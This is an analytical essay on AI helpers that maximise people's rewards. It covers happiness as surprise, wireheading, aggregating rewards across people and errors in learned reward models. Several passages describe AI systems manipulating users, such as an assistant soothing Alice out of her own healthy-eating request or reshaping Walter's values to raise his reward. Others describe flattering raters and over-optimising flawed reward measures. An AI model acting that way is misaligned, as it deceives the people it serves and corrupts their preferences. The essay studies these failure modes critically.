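A surprise is what a gamble paid minus its expected winnings, the amount it pays on average. If a gamble pays £2 or nothing with equal probability, its expected winnings are £1, so winning is a surprise of +£1 and losing is a surprise of −£1. All three weights were positive, and w₃ was larger than w₂, so losing left people less happy than before, even though expecting a win had made them slightly happier. The effects faded quickly. For a typical participant, a reward from five choices ago had only 8 percent of the effect of a reward just received.

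The same formula fitted the ratings of 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. A 2021 replication mostly confirmed the findings, according to FORRT's online atlas of replications.

Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how well they are going. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because it also gives sure rewards a positive weight, w₁. If someone received a sure £1 on every trial, their happiness would stay about 2.6 × w₁ above the baseline for as long as the payments continued. The researchers suggest that people would adjust to such a lasting change, but the task did not include one.

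A later experiment separated surprise from reward more cleanly. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. Players could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn from experience how likely it was to win. Their happiness depended more on how surprising their car's win or loss was than on how the points compared with what they could expect. A win by a car they thought had a 20 percent chance pleased them more than a win by the favourite. The games were brief and the stakes small, and a person's satisfaction with life may depend on different things.

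Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make surprise the whole of happiness. They treat reward as an artificial agent's pleasure and define its happiness at each step as

reward received + γ × future reward it now expects − future reward it expected before

This is the *temporal difference error*, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to correct their predictions. In one of the paper's examples, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just as the crew announce that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1 to her, she had expected 10 from the future and now expects 2, and γ = 0.9. Her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −7.2, although her reward has just gone up.

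Daswani and Leike have a good reason for not equating happiness with reward. If a programmer adds 10 to every reward an agent receives, its total reward rises, but it faces the same problem as before and should act the same way. It would be odd to say the change made it much happier. On their definition, the extra 10 no longer adds to the agent's happiness once the agent has learned to expect it.

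However, they prove that under this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad surprises balance out. If Walter's robot always serves the best possible dinner, he will come to expect it, and his happiness will be zero. The robot could make him happier, in this sense, by keeping his expectations low. But a man who eats well every night is surely better off than one who eats badly every night, even if neither is ever surprised. Surprise may therefore explain how feelings move around a baseline without measuring welfare.

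The evidence for the definition is also inconclusive. When Daswani and Leike tested it on the phone data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for the formula by Rutledge and colleagues. A model that used only recent rewards and ignored expectations reached 0.59. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so surprise and reward were hard to tell apart.

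### When the helper can change the reward

So far the robot has changed only what happens to Walter. It could also raise his reward by changing Walter himself.

One way to raise an agent's reward is to act directly on the reward signal, without bringing about the events that normally produce it. This is called *wireheading*, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. If the signal is pleasure and the pleasure lasts, a simple hedonist has to accept that the agent is better off, and many people take that as a reason to reject simple hedonism. On an objective list theory that includes friendship, someone with an electrode but no friends is badly off however high the signal goes.

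Even a hedonist should be careful about treating pursuit as evidence of pleasure. Nguyen and Berridge also let their rats earn the laser without the rod or its shocks. Some switched it on more than a thousand times in a session. Others ignored it, although the same stimulation had drawn them to the rod almost as strongly as it drew the first group. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an earlier study that paired similar stimulation with either sugar or cocaine. The rats pursued whichever one came with the stimulation and ignored the other. Stimulation can therefore create a powerful new goal without any sign that reaching it is pleasant. A helper that hooked Walter on a drug and then supplied it could satisfy much stronger urges than he had before and leave him enjoying his life less.

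A gentler way to raise people's reward is to make them easier to please. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and learns that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

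In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. They prove that, under fairly simple conditions, an AI will have a reason to change someone's reward function. Suppose the person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after changing from one to the other. An AI that adds up reward as the person feels it at the time will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

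For example, the most reward the robot can now get Walter is 4 an evening. If it spent ten evenings teaching him to love toast, he would get only 2 on each of those evenings, then 5 every evening afterwards. He would lose 10 × 2 = 20 during the lessons and gain 1 an evening after them, so he would make up the loss after 20 more evenings. Making the robot plan only one evening ahead would prevent the lessons but create other problems. For instance, clickbait pleases people at first and disappoints them later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead is more likely to show it.

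### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the choice with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Each exposure is worth −100 to Bob as he is now, but the first would make him a believer, to whom each exposure is worth +100. If we count leaving him alone as 0, three exposures total −300 by his present standards, +300 by a believer's standards, and −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 if we judge each one by his standards at the time.

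They compare eight rules for deciding whose standards to use:

| Rule | Rewards that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by changing people in ways that raise later rewards |
| Final | The person's at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection if it wins the person over |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
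| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their values, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
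| Unambiguous benefit | All those the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging by the initial reward fails for Derek, another example, although it seems the safest way to remove any motive for manipulation. Derek longs to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. If his AI assistant encouraged him to become one, he would come to hate it and receive a reward of −10 at every step. An assistant that served his original ambition would still keep him a poet indefinitely.

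Some of these rules resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the real-time rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like the final rule, which gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter the raters.

The right rule also depends on facts that aren't in the reward numbers. Suppose Bob's system encouraged him to practise the piano, which he hates now but would come to love. The rewards could still be −100 and +100, but most of us would object much less. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem is sometimes not enough to determine which influence is acceptable. They assumed that the AI knows every reward function and how it changes, so better inference would not help. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each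 other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### Does reward already include autonomy?

Hewson, who wants language models to maximise other people's reward, replies to some of these worries in a short supplement to the proposal for kind machines. Hewson suggests that people's reward functions already include autonomy, freedom and the other good things we wouldn't want a helper to overlook. If so, a helper that maximises the whole of Walter's reward has no reason to disregard his freedom.

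The reply works in simple cases. Suppose Walter asks for a salad, which is worth 2 to him. Chips are worth 4, but he loses 3 if the robot overrides his request. Overriding him to make chips would therefore be worth 1, so the robot makes the salad. Assistance games can handle Emily's wish to control her inbox in the same way.

Acting on inferred rewards works less well when people's wishes conflict with their urges. Someone with an addiction may sincerely want to stop and still take the drug every day. A reward function fitted to that behaviour will count the drug as rewarding, but it may give little weight to the wish to stop. Hewson expects a capable helper to learn rewards from feedback as well as observation, which would let the person say that they want to stop. The helper would still have to decide whether to rely on that statement or on the person's behaviour.

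The reply fails when the helper can change what the recipient values. If Walter stopped minding when the robot overrode him, chips would be worth 4 to him every evening, and the robot could double his reward by serving them. His love of autonomy gives the robot a reason to respect his choices tonight, but also a reason to weaken that love over the coming months.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a reward function evaluate changes to itself, so that Walter could object in advance to losing his independence. But once he had lost it, he would no longer object, and the robot would have to put his earlier view ahead of his later one. If it always did that, it would also hold him to views he had good reason to abandon. On an objective list theory that includes autonomy, Walter has lost something that was good for him, even though he no longer minds and his reward is higher than ever.

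## Whose rewards should count, and how much?

So far, Walter has had the robot mostly to himself. Suppose Ruth now moves in with her cat, and the neighbour downstairs can hear the robot vacuuming at night. Even a robot that knew exactly what each of them found rewarding would need a way to choose when their rewards conflict.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't leave that choice to the machine by having it follow the combined views of society, because society has no single combined view. Somebody first has to decide who has *standing* (whose views are included), how to measure those views and how to aggregate them. The AI can't settle these questions by consulting people, because it would first need to know whom to consult. Voting rights raised the same problem, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when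 men voted to give it to them.

The same decisions arise when a helper serves rewards instead of ethical views. Measuring now means inferring rewards, and aggregating means putting different agents' rewards on a common *scale* and choosing each one's *weight*. Designers can make these decisions without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine many people's values only implicitly. For example, if a company trains a chatbot on pooled ratings, the people who rate the most answers may have the most influence.

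### Who has standing?

The narrowest answer is to count only the user's rewards. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. It can go faster to save its passengers time, or slower to save energy, which is better for almost everyone else. In one study, how a car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by 13 percent. A car that learned to drive from its passengers would give no weight to anyone else.

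Hewson's aim of serving "all known individuals" goes much further, but it can give the helper a reason not to find out about strangers. If a stranger's future rewards are mostly negative, finding out about them lowers the total reward the helper is trying to increase. Sympathy reward gives people a similar reason to look away from suffering. Hewson thinks people should choose such an objective democratically, but they would still have to decide who gets a vote.

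In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) argues that AI should take into account every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The paper responds to *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky under which a superintelligent AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. Moret asks us to imagine an AI that did this only for the chief executive of the company that built it, or only for men. Everyone else would matter only as far as the executive, or men in general, cared about them. Likewise, if an AI extrapolated only human wishes, animals and future digital minds would matter only as far as humans cared about them, and factory farming suggests that this concern would not protect them well.

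One reply, which Moret attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that people care about animals, so an AI that serves people will look after animals too. A helper that serves intrinsic reward can't rely on this, because intrinsic reward leaves out people's concern for others. If the rewards of Ruth's cat don't count, the robot will feed the cat only for the pleasure Ruth gets from having a healthy cat around.

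Moret also considers whether including animals would make an AI serve predators' desire to kill, and answers that the wishes of their prey would weigh heavily against killing. The practical objections are harder to dismiss. An AI that valued digital minds but failed to recognise their suffering might create huge numbers of miserable ones. Pressing for animals to be included might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off. Moret therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to implement the proposal.

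If a chance of sentience is enough for moral standing, the simulated ghosts and chefs in experiments on helpers might qualify. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even the simple learning agents of the time deserved "a very small but nonzero degree" of moral consideration. Tomasik holds that sentience comes in degrees and that reinforcement learning is a simplified version of a process in animal brains that is relevant to the animals' well-being. Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than such an agent per learning update, but admits the number is made up. A laptop can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so a student's experiment might matter about as much as one insect.

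The weakest step is the inference from learning to welfare. Tomasik relies on evidence that dopamine in the brain works much like the error signal in reinforcement learning. But rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips when they taste sugar, so this resemblance may be better evidence of what drives an agent to pursue things than of whether it enjoys them.

### Finding an agent is not finding welfare

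A helper has to detect an agent before it can count that agent's rewards. Most methods for inferring rewards start with records that already show which part of the scene is the agent. Kuhn and colleagues left out this information in a small experiment on *agency detection*, the task of telling an agent's behaviour from other activity.

The researchers trained one agent to collect food in a 15 × 15 grid and another to reach the grid's lower-left edge. Their system started as a copy of the food collector's networks and watched the second agent move alongside a decoy that wandered at random. It tried to predict what would happen next by assuming that something like itself was choosing the moves, and adjusted its networks to fit what it saw. After 35 episodes, it played the edge game far better than a random walker and almost as well as the agent it had watched. To do this, it almost certainly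 had to distinguish the agent from the decoy.

The test shows that the system can pick out purposeful movement when the only alternative is random movement, but not that the thing it picks out has any welfare. The agent in the grid was a small program that lost 0.01 reward for each step and gained 1 at the edge, and nobody supposes that the system detected feelings in it. A helper that gave moral standing to whatever moved with a purpose would include a robot vacuum cleaner and could miss an injured animal lying still.

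Philosophers also disagree about what a helper should look for. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, so an AI with its own goals might have moral status even if it felt nothing. Evidence of agency would count for more on those accounts, though an agent in a 15 × 15 grid would still be far from the kind of mind Shulman and Bostrom discuss.

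### Why inferred rewards have no common unit

Suppose the robot serves only Walter and Ruth. It has to compare his rewards with hers, but their behaviour doesn't reveal the units. If the robot happened to infer rewards for Ruth that were ten times larger, she would count for ten times as much in a simple sum.

Rankings alone may not settle which option the robot should choose. Suppose Walter ranks three dinners as stew, curry, fish, Ruth ranks them curry, fish, stew, and the neighbour ranks them fish, stew, curry. Then a majority prefers stew to curry, curry to fish, and fish to stew. Baum observes that strength of preference could break this deadlock, but only if we can compare strengths between people.

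Most methods for comparing them adjust everyone's rewards to match in some respect. The robot might give everybody the same range, so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, or it might make each person's rewards add up to 1. Suppose it is choosing an outing for Walter and Ruth:

| Outing | Walter's inferred reward | Ruth's inferred reward | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal totals |
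|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Museum | 2 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| Walk | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With equal ranges they go to the museum, and with equal totals they go to the film. Equal totals work against Ruth because she likes two of the outings and has to divide her total between them. With equal ranges, adding an outing that nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose we add a boat trip, which is worth 0 to Ruth and −20 to Walter, who gets seasick. His range now runs from −20 to 10, so the gap between the museum and the walk shrinks to almost nothing on his scale, and the walk beats the museum by 1.67 to 1.63.

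Observing Walter and Ruth further would not show which method is right, because each method rests on a view about what it means to treat people equally. The sympathy framework relies on such a view when it gives the helper's and the recipient's reward weights the same total. Giving two people's rewards equal ranges implies that the difference between the best and worst options matters as much to one person as to the other, even if the worst option is a dull film for Walter and a broken leg for Ruth.

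Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to methods that give everyone an "equal say" on the basis of preferences alone. A digital thermostat might get as much say as a person. Such methods also ignore the emotional signs we use to judge how much somebody wants something. And powerful parties, who could do well on their own, may refuse to cooperate because they get no more than anyone else. Weighting people by their bargaining power would solve the third problem, but it comes close to "might makes right".

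Rewards also lack a natural zero. Tomasik considers an agent that balances a pole and receives 0 at each step until the pole falls, when it receives −1. If the agent runs for a fixed number of steps, adding 100 to every reward makes them all positive without changing its behaviour, so we can't tell from the sign whether it is suffering. A simple agent also has no concept of stopping, so we can't find the zero by seeing whether it would rather go on or stop.

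The missing zero does little harm while the helper serves a fixed group, since adding 100 to each of Ruth's rewards raises the film, the museum and the walk equally. It becomes a serious problem when the helper can decide who exists. If running another pole-balancer is worth +99 a step, the helper should start as many as it can, and if it is worth −1, it should start none. *Artificial Suffering and Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that reading the numbers literally also leads to the absurd conclusion that the best way to improve the world would be to train agents with enormous rewards, since extra computer memory can store longer numbers.

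### Utility monsters and copies

Some differences in reward might be real. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If Walter gets 1 unit of reward from each chip and the monster gets 1,000, a robot that maximises total reward will give every chip to the monster. Nozick used the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being.

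Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn this thought experiment into a practical problem. They prefer the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe several ways to make one. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year. It could be designed so that its pleasures don't fade through boredom and tolerance, as ours do. It could also have wishes that are trivially easy to grant, such as that somebody press a particular red button at least once.

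Digital minds could also be numerous. Suppose, as Shulman and Bostrom do, that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The energy for one month of human life could then support 120 months of digital life instead. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates one being that outweighs us with many beings that outweigh us collectively.

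A safeguard against a single monster may not work against many copies of an ordinary digital mind. Scaling everyone's rewards to the same range would stop the monster, since its best outcome would count for no more than Walter's. But a thousand copies would each count as much as Walter. Giving less weight to further gains for those who are already well off has the same limitation. If the helper adds up the square roots of rewards, one monster with a reward of 10,000 counts for only 100, while 10,000 copies with a reward of 1 each together count for 10,000.

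According to Baum, if each copy of an AI has standing, whoever can copy it can outvote everyone else. If copies have no standing, we exclude minds that may deserve standing as much as we do, merely because there are too many of them. Baum compares this exclusion to the white minority's rule over the black majority in apartheid South Africa.

Animals already raise the problem of how to weigh very large populations. Tomasik cites an estimate of ten billion billion insects. If each counted for a hundred-millionth as much as a person, insects would still outweigh humanity about twelve to one. In an online discussion, Moret conceded that if an AI served the present wishes of all sentient beings, those of ants or dust mites might determine what it does. He relied on extrapolating beings' wishes to prevent this. An agent that acts on others' current rewards without extrapolating them lacks that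 safeguard.

An AI helper might also create new minds whose rewards outweigh ours. If it maximises the satisfaction of everyone who will exist after it acts, the easiest plan is to make billions of minds that want a red button pressed, and press it. Moret proposes that the AI serve, at each moment, only the beings that exist then. They would decide whether to create others, knowing that any newcomers would then count too. This removes the AI's motive to create such minds, but somebody else could still create them for the AI to count. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people might try to influence an AI by changing who belongs to society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

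### Harsanyi's case for adding up

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. His *aggregation theorem* is about society's preferences, but we can state it for a helper. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among risky options are consistent enough for us to describe the person as maximising an average, or *expected*, utility.
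2. The helper's preferences are consistent in the same way, and it uses the same probabilities as everyone else.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the helper is too.

It follows that the helper must rank options by a weighted sum:

helper's utility = w₁ × (first person's utility) + w₂ × (second person's utility) + … + a constant

If the helper also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can take all the weights to be positive.

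The theorem rules out many ways of combining rewards. Suppose the robot can give Walter and Ruth 2 each, or toss a coin and give one of them 4 and the other 0. Each of them expects 2 from the toss, so both are indifferent, and by the third assumption the robot should be too. But a robot that cared only about the worse-off person would prefer the equal split, because it would score the split at 2 and either result of the toss at 0. A robot that multiplied the two rewards, as the agents at the bottleneck did with their utilities, would also prefer the split, scoring it at 4 and either result of the toss at 0.

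Egalitarians can use this example to argue against the theorem. After the toss, one person is certain to have nothing, and a helper may reasonably mind that even if neither person minded beforehand. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem also gives no weight to fair procedures. If there is one slice of cake and the robot gives Walter and Ruth equal weight, it is indifferent between handing the slice to Walter and tossing a coin for it. Most of us would think the toss fairer, because it gives Ruth a chance.

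The other assumptions are also open to doubt. Some people hold values they refuse to trade off. In Baum's example, one person believes nobody should ever cause excessive pollution, and another believes nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI that tried to measure the strength of these views might find both infinite. It could cap them, but that would misrepresent both people.

People also disagree about probabilities. If Walter and Ruth are each 80 percent sure of winning a bet on a race, they both prefer to bet. A helper that knows they can't both be right has less reason to be pleased for them.

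Even if we accept every assumption, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, as Shulman and Bostrom note. We can multiply Walter's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10 without changing any decision, so a weight means nothing until we have chosen a scale. The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure welfare at all. They summarise how a person chooses among risks, and we need a further argument to show that they also measure how well the person's life goes.

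### Helpers with several principals

A helper that adds up people's rewards also gives them a reason to mislead it. In an ordinary assistance game, the human and the robot share one reward function, so the human gains nothing by lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, called *principals*. The robot watches each person act, infers their rewards and tries to maximise the sum, but each person cares only about their own reward.

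Suppose the robot sets the heating by averaging the temperatures that Walter and Ruth choose for themselves. Walter likes 20°C and Ruth likes 24°C, so the robot picks 22°C. If Ruth turns her own dial to 28°C while the robot is watching, the average becomes 24°C, the temperature she wants. Walter could respond by turning his dial down to 12°C, which would bring the average back to 20°C. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations is open to this kind of exaggeration, and that a computer can quickly find the best way to exploit it.

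A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that no acceptable rule can always prevent people from gaining by watching what others do and adjusting their own behaviour. The only rules that can are those that let one person choose, those that allow just two outcomes, and lotteries between such rules.

Fickinger and colleagues get round this by making dishonest demonstrations reduce the demonstrator's own reward. If Ruth has to live at 28°C while she demonstrates, she may decide that lying isn't worth it. They call a mechanism *collegial* when people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions. Suppose Ruth makes a single choice in which rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and she cares β times as much about her demonstration as about what the robot does later. A dishonest demonstration reduces her weighted reward by at least β, and the robot's response can add at most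 M, so honesty is always best if β is greater than M.

This condition is hard to meet, because a household robot may work for years after a few days of watching. But weaker incentives still help. When three voters choose among three options by simple majority, a third of the possible reward functions give a voter some reason to vote strategically. If voters care as much about the direct consequences of their own vote as about the result, the share falls to a ninth.

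Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when lying has no consequences. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues suggest this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. Baum blames a rule that gave more influence to whoever talked to Tay most, and thinks giving each person equal influence might have worked better.

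Honest demonstrations can still be uninformative, because they show only what each person likes best. Suppose two people value three options as follows:

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The middle option is best overall, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that works with each person in turn and carries out each of their choices only once, so that people work down their lists of preferences. An option earns 1 point from each person who picks it first, half a point from each who picks it second, and a third of a point from each who picks it third. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its points.

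In this example, the middle option earns 1 point and the others earn 1⅓ each. The scoring favours the wrong options because the robot has learned the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the best possible sum exceeds what the robot achieves on average by at most a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

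### Counting the same reward twice

Even a helper that gives everyone equal weight can favour some people by accident. Suppose it serves A, who gives B's reward a weight of 1, and B, who is selfish.

| Option | A's intrinsic reward | B's intrinsic reward | Sum of intrinsic rewards | A's effective reward | B's effective reward | Sum of effective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
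| Y | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose option X gives A an intrinsic reward of 5 and B nothing, while option Y gives B 3 and A nothing. B is selfish, but A cares about B as much as about themselves. Intrinsic rewards favour X by 5 to 3, and A prefers X by the same margin. A helper that adds up effective rewards, which include how much each person cares about the other, still chooses Y by 6 to 5, because it counts B's 3 once for B and again through A. If A had been selfish too, the helper would have chosen X, so A misses out on a reward of 5 by caring about B.

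In a larger group, a selfish person's reward counts once for that person and again, in part, for everyone who cares about them. If ten friends each give that person's reward a weight of 0.5, it counts six times as much as the reward of someone with no friends. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to utilitarian arguments for this reason in the 1970s. He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what one has oneself, from *external* preferences, about what others should have. He argued that if we count external preferences, how well someone does will depend partly on how much other people like or respect them.

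The effect is worse when people are hostile. If ten neighbours each give Ruth's reward a weight of −0.2, it counts 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 times in the sum of effective rewards. A helper that maximised that sum would try to make her miserable. Harsanyi defended adding up utilities but wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that such goodwill can't require us to help one person hurt another. He would still have counted a malicious person's other preferences.

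Using intrinsic rewards should deal with both problems only to the extent that the helper recognizes friendly and hostile concern as concern for others, and so removes it. In the altruism-level model, an agent's intrinsic reward may depend on anything in the state of the world, including another person's pain. If a bully enjoys watching anyone suffer, the model might count this as part of the bully's intrinsic reward, and the helper would then serve it. To prevent this, the designer would need a list of antisocial pleasures. Baum warns that ideas about who is mad or antisocial have changed greatly over time, so any such list may reflect the prejudices of its day.

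Removing friendly concern also has a drawback, because caring about others can be part of one's own good. When a woman's son recovers from an illness, desire theorists would say her own life goes better, and most hedonists would count her relief. If A feels 3 units of joy at B's good fortune, option Y produces 6 units of pleasure with no double counting. But if A's weight of 1 means only that A would make sacrifices for B, Y produces 3, even though A's choices could be the same in both cases.

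Dworkin's objection would still apply to the mother's joy, since a boy whose mother adores him would get more of the helper's time than an orphan with the same illness. A helper could avoid this by using intrinsic rewards to decide what each person gets, and then letting people give it away. For example, if the robot serves Walter the last of the chips and he passes them to Ruth, the robot shouldn't return them to him.

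## How do errors in inferred rewards turn into harm?

Even if the household has agreed whose rewards count and how much, the robot still has to estimate those rewards, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

Walter's oven breaks, and for three weeks he eats toast every evening. The robot has no information about the broken oven, so it infers that Walter prefers toast to a hot dinner. It buys bread in bulk and cancels his vegetable delivery, which leaves him with nothing to cook once the oven works again.

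The mistake began in the robot's data, spread to its estimate and then its actions, and ended with Walter's dinner. It could have grown or shrunk at each step. For the step from data to estimate, *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula. An observer who is wrong about where an action leads can misjudge its reward by up to

γ × the sum, over all results, of (error in the result's probability) × (value of the result)

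Suppose the robot thinks the oven works 90 percent of the time, but it works only 10 percent of the time. If a working oven leads to a dinner worth 5, a broken one leads to nothing, and γ = 0.9, the inferred reward for trying to cook can be off by 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. This error does little harm if the robot uses its estimate only to decide where to keep the bread, but it does more if the robot also plans the shopping.

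### When small errors stay small

Let e be the largest error in the estimated reward for any action in any situation. The robot chooses the policy that looks best on its estimates. Three steps show that this policy can't be much worse than the best one:

1. The robot misjudges each step of a policy by at most e. It therefore misjudges the policy's total by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which adds up to e ÷ (1 − γ).
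2. The best policy looks at most e ÷ (1 − γ) worse than it is, and the policy the robot chooses looks at least as good as that.
3. The chosen policy may be up to e ÷ (1 − γ) worse than it looks.

Walter therefore loses at most 2e ÷ (1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so he loses at most 2 percent of that total. The first step is standard, and *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) also uses it. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) makes the same comparison between policies when the errors are in a model of the environment.

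A larger error doesn't always cause a loss. The shaped rewards that made Walter seem to love walking into his kitchen were wrong by as much as 10. With γ = 0.9, the bound would allow a loss of 200, but a robot that used those rewards to plan his usual dinners would lose nothing.

### Errors where the helper has no data

The bound requires accurate estimates everywhere, but a robot that learns from behaviour can check its estimates only in situations where it has seen behaviour, and its own actions may take it into other situations. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. A reward model learns from one range of answers, and training then steers the language model towards the answers the reward model scores highest, including answers outside that range.

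A low average error gives much less protection than a low maximum error. Suppose the robot's estimates are correct for 99 percent of its data and wrong by 1 for the rest, so the average error is again 0.01. If the robot rates a worthless action at 1 and takes that action at every step, Walter can lose all 100 instead of 2.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy, but how low it has to be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, some datasets allow a policy with high *regret*, meaning that it earns far less reward than the best policy. Penalising the learner for departing from familiar behaviour doesn't remove the problem in general.

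*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model produces two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each and a third answer 2 percent of the time. The true quality of the three answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The learned reward gives 60 percent of its weight to quality and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature, on which the rare answer scores very highly. This reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly, so it would pass most checks, but it rates the rare answer highest. Average quality is 0.74 before optimisation and falls to 0.4 if the model always gives the highest-reward answer.

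Not every error is harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a common training method that gradually makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Errors about answers that the model almost never gives had little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer could even help, because the model might otherwise settle on it before finding a better one. When they tested reward models for language models, the usual accuracy score often predicted training results poorly. A score that accounted for which errors do harm usually predicted those results better, but sometimes still only weakly.

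### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even errors that average zero cause problems when a helper picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose ten dinners are all worth 0 to Walter, and the robot's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has about a 93 percent chance of being below 1.5, so the chance that all ten are below 1.5 is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 percent. The highest estimate is therefore above 1.5 about half the time, and on average it is 1.54 too high. With 100 dinners, the average rises to 2.5.

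Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a standard formula in which the average for N options is at most √(2 ln N), or about 5.3 for a million options. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures.

Walter loses nothing if all ten dinners are equally good, but he does lose when the robot gives up something known to be good for something that only looks better. If his usual dinner is reliably worth 1, and the robot replaces it with the best-looking of ten untried dinners that are each worth 0, he will usually be 1 worse off.

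A robot that tries changes and keeps those that seem to work has a similar problem. Suppose a change makes Walter worse off by 1, and the robot measures its effect with a standard deviation of 1. The robot will see an improvement about 16 percent of the time. When it does, it will keep the change, and its measurement will be too high by 1.53 on average, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). It will therefore think it has made Walter better off by about 0.5.

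Optimising harder against a faulty measure can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a system that draws several outputs and keeps the one that scores highest on such a measure. A single random output has an average true reward of 0.31. Choosing from more outputs raises this to about 0.68, because the measure is partly right. When the system draws even more outputs, it nearly always picks a rare, poor one that the measure overrates, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. A designer who stopped testing near the peak would wrongly conclude that more optimisation was safe.

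### Wrong models of the recipient

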